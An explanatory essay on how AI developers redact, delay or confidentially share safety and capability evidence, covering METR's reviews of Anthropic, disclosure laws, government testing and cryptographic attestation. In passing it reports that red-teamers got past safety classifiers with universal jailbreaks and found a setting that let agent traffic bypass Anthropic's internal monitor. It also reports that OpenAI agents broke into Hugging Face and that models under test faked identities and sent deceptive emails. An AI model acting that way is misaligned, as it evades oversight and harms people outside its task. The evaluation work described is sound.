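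Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card with its safety results until mid-April, explaining that the first release was experimental. The delay kept little from rivals, who could test the model from the first day. The public lost more information, because outsiders can't easily reproduce pre-mitigation results or see why a developer thinks a model is safe to release. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

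Delay works best when the withheld detail will stop being dangerous. For example, OpenAI can safely name the software in its Sandbox Bench test once the maintainers have fixed the flaws. A capability result also becomes less useful to rivals as they catch up, but if a developer waits for that, the public learns about the risk late. The same delay hides more progress when models improve faster, so if the rate of improvement doubles, a three-month delay hides as much as a six-month delay used to.

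### Anthropic's rule on redactions

When a developer redacts a document, a full version still exists, and someone outside the company can check what was removed. Anthropic has made such checks part of its risk reporting since October 2025, when it published a pilot report on sabotage. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

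Anthropic allowed cuts to the public text where a passage could help someone cause harm or was commercially sensitive. An internal review team and METR, the outside evaluator, read the full text and could comment on whether the cuts were reasonable. METR received drafts with and without the redactions, asked follow-up questions, and obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk.

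Although removing attack instructions from a report protects possible victims, removing commercial secrets mainly protects the company. It protects the public only if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous, which depends on how the race between developers works. The company also has an interest in what counts as commercially sensitive, so it is more important for an outsider to read the full text when commercial secrets are removed.

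Anthropic continued to show METR the full text in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, discusses both the argument and the redactions. METR thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole, but that more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic again gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report.

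### What METR found in earlier reviews

Until November 2026, redactions had rarely affected what METR could conclude in public. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato said that it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI from the published version. These removals did not change METR's conclusions or tone. In its early 2026 study of four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

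The companies often had the formal power to change far more of METR's text than they did. For the Mythos 5.1 system card in September, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off on the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication. Anthropic made no redactions. The three METR researchers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions.

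A reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously even if it is never used. METR also depends on companies for access, and in November it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they give it access again.

A developer can also withhold a lot of evidence without redacting anything. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific cuts for METR to comment on, although it relied on a staff survey and other evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

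METR's May review, which drew on more of that evidence, shows why omissions matter. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. The survey was small and poorly framed, and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which a reader of the summary could hardly have noticed. The argument focused on full automation and neglected the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

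METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in the months since its release. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most detailed study of a single company, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

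The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them. It did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

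METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

#### The findings

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR was less sure how far the gains extended to open-ended work, and its team was not unanimous.

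| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period, using all the evidence | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's capabilities index compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
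| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80% | "substantially uncertain" |

The confidence interval for the index covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty about which models to include and how difficult the tests are, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models may be less closely tuned to such tests than other developers' models.

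The estimate of AI's share was a subjective judgement. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher reported trying many more ideas because AI had removed the day or two of coding that each used to take. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

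In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers told METR about "signs of life".

#### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, which they did. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

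METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR concluded that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible for the information about bottlenecks, because a competitor that knew what was holding Anthropic back would know where to spend its own money. But the public needs the same information to judge whether research will keep accelerating, since a bottleneck may stop it.

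The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. METR published enough of the index trend for readers to examine it and use it in their own calculations. Readers have much less evidence for judging how much of the acceleration AI caused or how long it will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from the assessment that METR had observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Readers can't check the claim about bottlenecks against the details Anthropic removed.

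The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration has already met a challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Here, labour includes work by people and by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power that runs their experiments. If AI doubles labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers were becoming more productive would have a strong reason to give them more computing power. With that added compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

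METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute used for experiments. Figures for Anthropic's R&D compute use over time would do much to settle the disagreement. Without them, outsiders who want to know whether to regulate models or the computing power behind them have to rely on assumptions.

Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and capabilities work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. The public might have learned something about the company's priorities from such a check without it revealing much about how capable its models were.

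### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November documents also showed what Anthropic had left out of its public risk report in August. There, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

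From figures in the private version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the main indicators Anthropic uses. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but the difference matters because a doubling of the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. "Less than two" suggests that the company is below the line, while "roughly two" suggests that it may already have reached it. For example, if the central estimate were 1.95 with an invented standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be a 43% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic believed that its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not to near zero.

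"Roughly two" probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much more, because Anthropic had already disclosed that AI was speeding up its research considerably, and neither phrase reveals how. A rival might have invested slightly more in AI research tools if it had known that the effect was near the top of the possible range. Readers trying to work out whether Anthropic was about to cross one of its own thresholds lost more than rivals did.

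METR's review found it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted text.

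### The request from the British Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's complete assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

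Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, so Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not discuss them individually.

White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. White accepted that the cuts made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess." So Anthropic was asking a parliamentary committee to accept a finding about the speed of AI progress while withholding much of the evidence for it.

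Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking only for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". In Byrne's view, the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with one another ahead of public safety.

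Anthropic's stated reason is weaker against this second request, because a competitor gains nothing from a document that only a committee reads, unless somebody leaks it. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, and it might say that members of Parliament are poorly placed to interpret raw data on model training. White makes neither argument in the letter. A confidential copy would let people with no stake in Anthropic's success judge whether the company had cut too much, although the public still could not check METR's work.

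### What readers can infer from silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, explained why a company should find it hard to stay silent. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each developer knows its own score, wants readers to believe it is high, and must tell the truth if it publishes.

If nobody published, readers would assume that every developer had the average score of 50, so developers with higher scores would do better by publishing. Readers would then realise that the developers who hadn't published were all below 50 and would assume an average of 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads readers to assume the worst of any developer that withholds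 a result.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if publishing harms the publisher. Suppose publishing does a developer harm equivalent to losing 10 points, because competitors learn something from it. Developers scoring below 20 now keep quiet. A developer scoring exactly 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes, and also with 10 if it says nothing, because readers assume the average score of the silent group. If the harm is 30 points, everyone below 60 keeps quiet. In this example, silence still lowers readers' estimate of a developer's score, but they no longer assume the worst possible result.

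Capability results are different because the strongest developers may lose most by publishing. Suppose that the score now measures capability, and developers want investors to notice it. Most developers still lose 10 points by publishing, but those above 80 lose 60, because rivals could learn from a breakthrough. Developers above 80 then stay silent, and so do those below about 54. The silent developers' average score is about 44, and 27% of them scored above 80. Readers can't tell whether a silent developer has a valuable result or a disappointing one. This helps the weak developers, because readers would otherwise assume that their average score was only 10.

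Silence is also hard to interpret when outsiders don't know whether a result exists. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, analysed this problem in 1985. In the safety example, suppose that publishing is free but 30% of developers have never run the test. Developers that ran it and scored below about 35 can now stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from those that never ran it. An unexplained gap in a system card may therefore mean that the developer found something worrying, or only that it skipped the test to save money.

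METR's redaction statements remove some of this uncertainty. A reader of the November assessment knows that the missing evidence exists, roughly what kind it is, and that METR took it into account, which is a good reason not to assume the worst about the main conclusion. The statements also give competitors a small clue. If Anthropic believes that details of its bottlenecks would speed up other developers, it presumably thinks they have not already worked those details out.

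Any company could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing passage, and METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes it less likely that the cuts conceal one clear and alarming fact, but readers have to rely on METR's description of the evidence.

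## Rounded-off public reports and confidential reports to regulators and evaluators

A developer that does not want to publish a full result can publish a less precise version, or show the full result to a few people who agree to keep it confidential. Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of METR's assessment, and under American and European rules, some safety information already goes only to officials.

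### How much a rounded result gives away

Coarsening a result means publishing it in less detail, for example as a risk category instead of a score. Information theory offers a way to measure how much a rival still learns. An answer that the rival thought had probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if the rival thought both answers were equally likely.

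Suppose that a model's capability falls on one of 16 levels, and that a rival thinks they are all equally likely. An exact score then carries 4 bits. If the developer reports only whether the model has reached the top level, a "no" carries just 0.09 bits, because the rival expected it 15 times out of 16. On average, the report carries

(1/16) × 4 + (15/16) × 0.09 ≈ 0.34 bits

But a "yes" reveals all 4 bits, because only one level fits it. This kind of report therefore fully exposes an exceptional model, the kind rivals most want to know about, while hiding almost everything about an ordinary one.

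Wider categories reveal less about an exceptional model. If the developer sorts the 16 levels into four bands of four, every report gives 2 bits of information, and a rival that reads "top band" still can't tell which of four levels the model reached. The public also learns less, since a model could climb three levels within a band without changing the published category.

If a rival's own tests have already narrowed the model down to the top two levels, either answer in the yes-or-no report reveals the exact level. A member of the public who hears "no" can rule out only one level in 16. Coarsening can therefore hide more from the public than from a well-informed rival. A series of coarse reports may also reveal the exact level. Four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one level in 16 if each answer halves the remaining possibilities.

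### Comparisons, normalised figures and pooled findings

Publishing a comparison with an earlier model can reveal as much as publishing a band. In the example, a rival that has placed the old model at level 12 and learns that the new one is better has only four possible levels left for the new one.

Normalised figures show how a quantity changes but not how large it is. For example, a company could report that it uses 2.5 times as much computing power internally as it did in January without revealing how many chips it uses. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting computing power this way because outsiders could follow the pace of AI research without seeing exactly how a company divides its resources. However, the trend may be what a rival wants to know, as it was with OpenAI's pretraining losses. If even a summary of a figure could intensify competition, Charnock and colleagues would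 share it only with regulators or with outsiders bound by non-disclosure agreements.

They also suggest combining delay with confidential reporting. A developer would tell auditors and regulators immediately which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public a little later. Regulators could then act during the delay.

A report that pools findings from several companies can hide which company each finding came from. In its four-company study, METR let the companies anonymise their non-public information and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them.

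Pooling hides less from the other participants, who know their own results. If a report gives four companies' average score as 60, a company that scored 48 can work out that the other three averaged 64. If the report says only that one of the four has a model that can break into hardened systems, an outsider might give each company a 25% chance of having it, while a participant without such a model would give each of the others 33%.

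### What the law sends to the public and to officials

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all divide safety information between the public and officials. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act, which is closely modeled on it, takes effect in January 2027. The European code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

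| | Published | Sent only to officials | What the public version may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
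| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on new models | Quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use, and incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

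The California and New York rules in the table apply to large developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets a limit of two to 15 days, depending on severity.

A California developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the redaction was justified.

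Officials may still not see much detail. California's emergency services office receives a summary of each assessment of internal use, and that summary may contain far less than Anthropic showed METR. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must make public. A company can comply by publishing a fairly general account, and most companies will have commercial reasons to do so.

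### Testing by governments

The British and American governments also test models under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their protections. Keeping the findings confidential benefited the public, because attackers could have used them until the companies fixed the weaknesses.

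In 2026, the US government became more closely involved in model releases. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had worked with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model.

President Trump had ordered officials in June to make such testing routine. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The order does not authorise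 compulsory licensing.

Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. During the review, a company's own employees may have only limited access to the model, which would restrict internal use as well as public release.

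The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful content redacted.

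On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and that disclosing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal to produce key documents despite a September agreement. The government does not appear to have published the framework since.

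There is a good case for keeping the test questions and the list of early customers secret, because developers could train their models on public questions and the customer list is commercially valuable. But publishing which models the framework covers, who reviews them and what happens when a model does badly would reveal almost nothing about how capable any particular model is.

Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. Smaller developers have another complaint, because only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework, and those companies know rules that smaller competitors may have to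 guess.

The secrecy may affect testing abroad too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models.

### When the confidential readers are rivals

Developers also exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

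This makes sense for a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, since each company can fix its own models without telling attackers how the jailbreak works. Sharing capability results this way would reverse the usual purpose of confidentiality, because the companies best able to use the information would receive it while the public would not. A developer worried about helping its competitors has good reason to share weaknesses through the Forum but keep its capability results to itself.

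### Proposals for reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish a high-level account of the models it uses for important internal work, and give the details confidentially to regulators or to evaluators such as METR. The developer would do this at least every 90 days, and sooner if its use of the models changed significantly.

| Subject | Examples of what the developer would report | Benefit | Competitive or other risk |
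|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump | Rivals may learn of a new training run or a shift in strategy |
| Use | The tasks models do, and how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how large an accident might be | Rivals may copy a workflow or a new use |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models and tests the monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers may find them too |
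| Governance | Who can use the models, and for what | Outsiders can see who controls them | Poor practices may damage the company's reputation |

Charnock and colleagues think four disclosures would bring large benefits with little burden or risk to companies. Only one concerns capability, and it is just a broad comparison of internal and public models. The others are the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the safeguards it has in place, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews. If a company reported that experts review 20% of these changes, the public would learn something important about oversight. Competitors would learn that the company trusts its models with a lot of the work, but not how capable the models are.

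Reports are hard to check without access to the models, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer could understate its risks.

### How much evaluators need to see

More access lets evaluators check a developer's claims, but it also gives them more information that they could leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and receive minimal technical information. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest level, they can examine the model fully and retrain it.

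The paper suggests the lowest level of access for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in capability. Evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability when they have limited access or little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, which companies usually keep secret. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Full access is most useful for models with a large jump in capability, and competitors would most like to have the secrets of those same models.

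*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices, on company laptops, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of risk assessment. The developer would not have to send sensitive material over the internet, and the evaluators could question staff and follow up on anything unexpected.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. METR found several weaknesses, including a single setting that could make the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so that the traffic bypassed the monitor. METR thought that someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed this. A public report of the flaw after it is fixed gives rivals no estimate of how capable Anthropic's models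 are.

In July and August, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or query the infrastructure data directly, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has also promised ongoing access.

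Evaluators who work in a developer's office will overhear things unrelated to their evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, screening what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Under such rules, an evaluator might pose less risk than an ordinary engineer, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

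Under the proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control of it. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unflattering, and the evaluators would say whether the removed material was important to their conclusions. How much the developer could withhold would depend on what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits on redaction that would allow cuts for commercial sensitivity. Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding much of METR's November assessment.

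### Whether the public can trust the reader

When only a few people see the evidence, everyone else has to trust them, unless the developer can prove its result cryptographically. The terms of METR's four-company study show how much trust this can require. METR prepared a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. Until then, any company could have left the study without the public finding out. METR marked redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any indication in the text.

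METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements, and METR stood by its conclusions. Because METR disclosed these terms, readers can decide how far to trust the report, though they can't assume that an absence of criticism means METR found nothing to criticize.

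### Leaks and the power to act

Each additional reader of a confidential report makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. Courts can also force disclosure. One ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might fear being ordered to hand over an evaluator's notes.

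Giving evaluators access to a model can cause harm even if nobody leaks anything. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. The models invented identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off important safeguards. A tester that receives a model without its usual safeguards is also responsible for containing it.

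A confidential warning is of little use if the recipient can't respond to it. California's emergency services office cannot stop a release under SB 53. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own safety framework, but that is trivial for the largest developers. It may also be hard to show that a company has broken its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries and found a median of 18%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. The European Commission has stronger powers and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

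Evaluators have no such powers. Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings in March, but METR's public report describes no procedure for what to do if Anthropic had refused. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators be able to take unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body. This would help only if the board or government body were willing and able to overrule the company's managers.

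### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Confidential reporting also depends on employees being willing to talk to the people checking their company. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), from the Associated Press, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

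The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A company needs to be able to discipline staff who reveal its secrets, and even an approved evaluator may not be entitled to everything. But if employees can't tell which answers might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may not realise what it is missing.

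SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients. A developer could fill this gap by agreeing in writing, in advance, what its staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for answering questions within those limits.

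## Cryptographic and hardware proof of evaluation results

An attestation is a cryptographic or hardware-backed proof that a stated test, run on a stated model, gave a stated result. It could reduce the public's need to trust the few people who see a confidential test result. In principle, a developer could prove that its model scored below a limit on a dangerous-capability test without revealing the model, the questions or the exact score. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads.

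### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real, but measuring one could reveal its design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, objected that these devices make inspections much more complex and are hard to certify, which could reduce confidence in an agreement. They proposed a protocol that avoids recording the secret design information.

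The inspector compares each item with a reference item that both sides accept as a genuine warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through the item, and an array of detectors counts those that come out the other side. Before the inspection, the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the "negative" of the reference item. In simulated data shown by Glaser (2015), the full count was 5,000. If a genuine warhead would let 1,200 neutrons through to one detector, the host preloads that detector with 3,800. A genuine item brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image that contains no information about the design. If someone has removed material and 1,500 neutrons get through, that detector reaches 5,300 and stands out.

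The host could cheat by preloading an array to match a dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference item and which on the test item. An array made for the dummy produces the wrong image if the inspector uses it on the reference item. A cheating host therefore has a one in two chance of going undetected in each round, and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five.

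*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) described the idea and included calculations in which the method detected missing material without revealing any information. According to Cosmos, Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects. The inspector learns only that the test item matches the reference item, so if the reference item is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass.

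### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix a model or a score in advance without revealing it. To commit to a model, the developer runs the model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the developer can't swap models later without being detected. A short value such as a test score needs extra protection, because if a test has 101 possible scores, a rival could hash all 101 and see which one matches. Appending a long, secret random number to the score before hashing it prevents this.

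A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Running a language model consists of a vast number of additions and multiplications, so a developer can write "this model gave this answer" as a huge set of equations. In many systems, software encodes the equations as polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and there are 2^124 points to choose from, a false calculation passes a check with probability of at most

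10^6 / 2^124 ≈ 5 × 10^−32

A few checks are therefore enough, and random masking hides the secret values. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the developer.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what runs inside. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer. With a zero-knowledge proof, they have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

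### One protocol, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and built a protocol for running tests in an enclave (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Suppose a developer wants to use it to show that its model scores below 40 out of 100 on an evaluator's secret biology test.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, so that it can't substitute a weaker one after learning about the test.
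2. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program, and the evaluator publishes a commitment to both. The program will output only whether the score is below 40.
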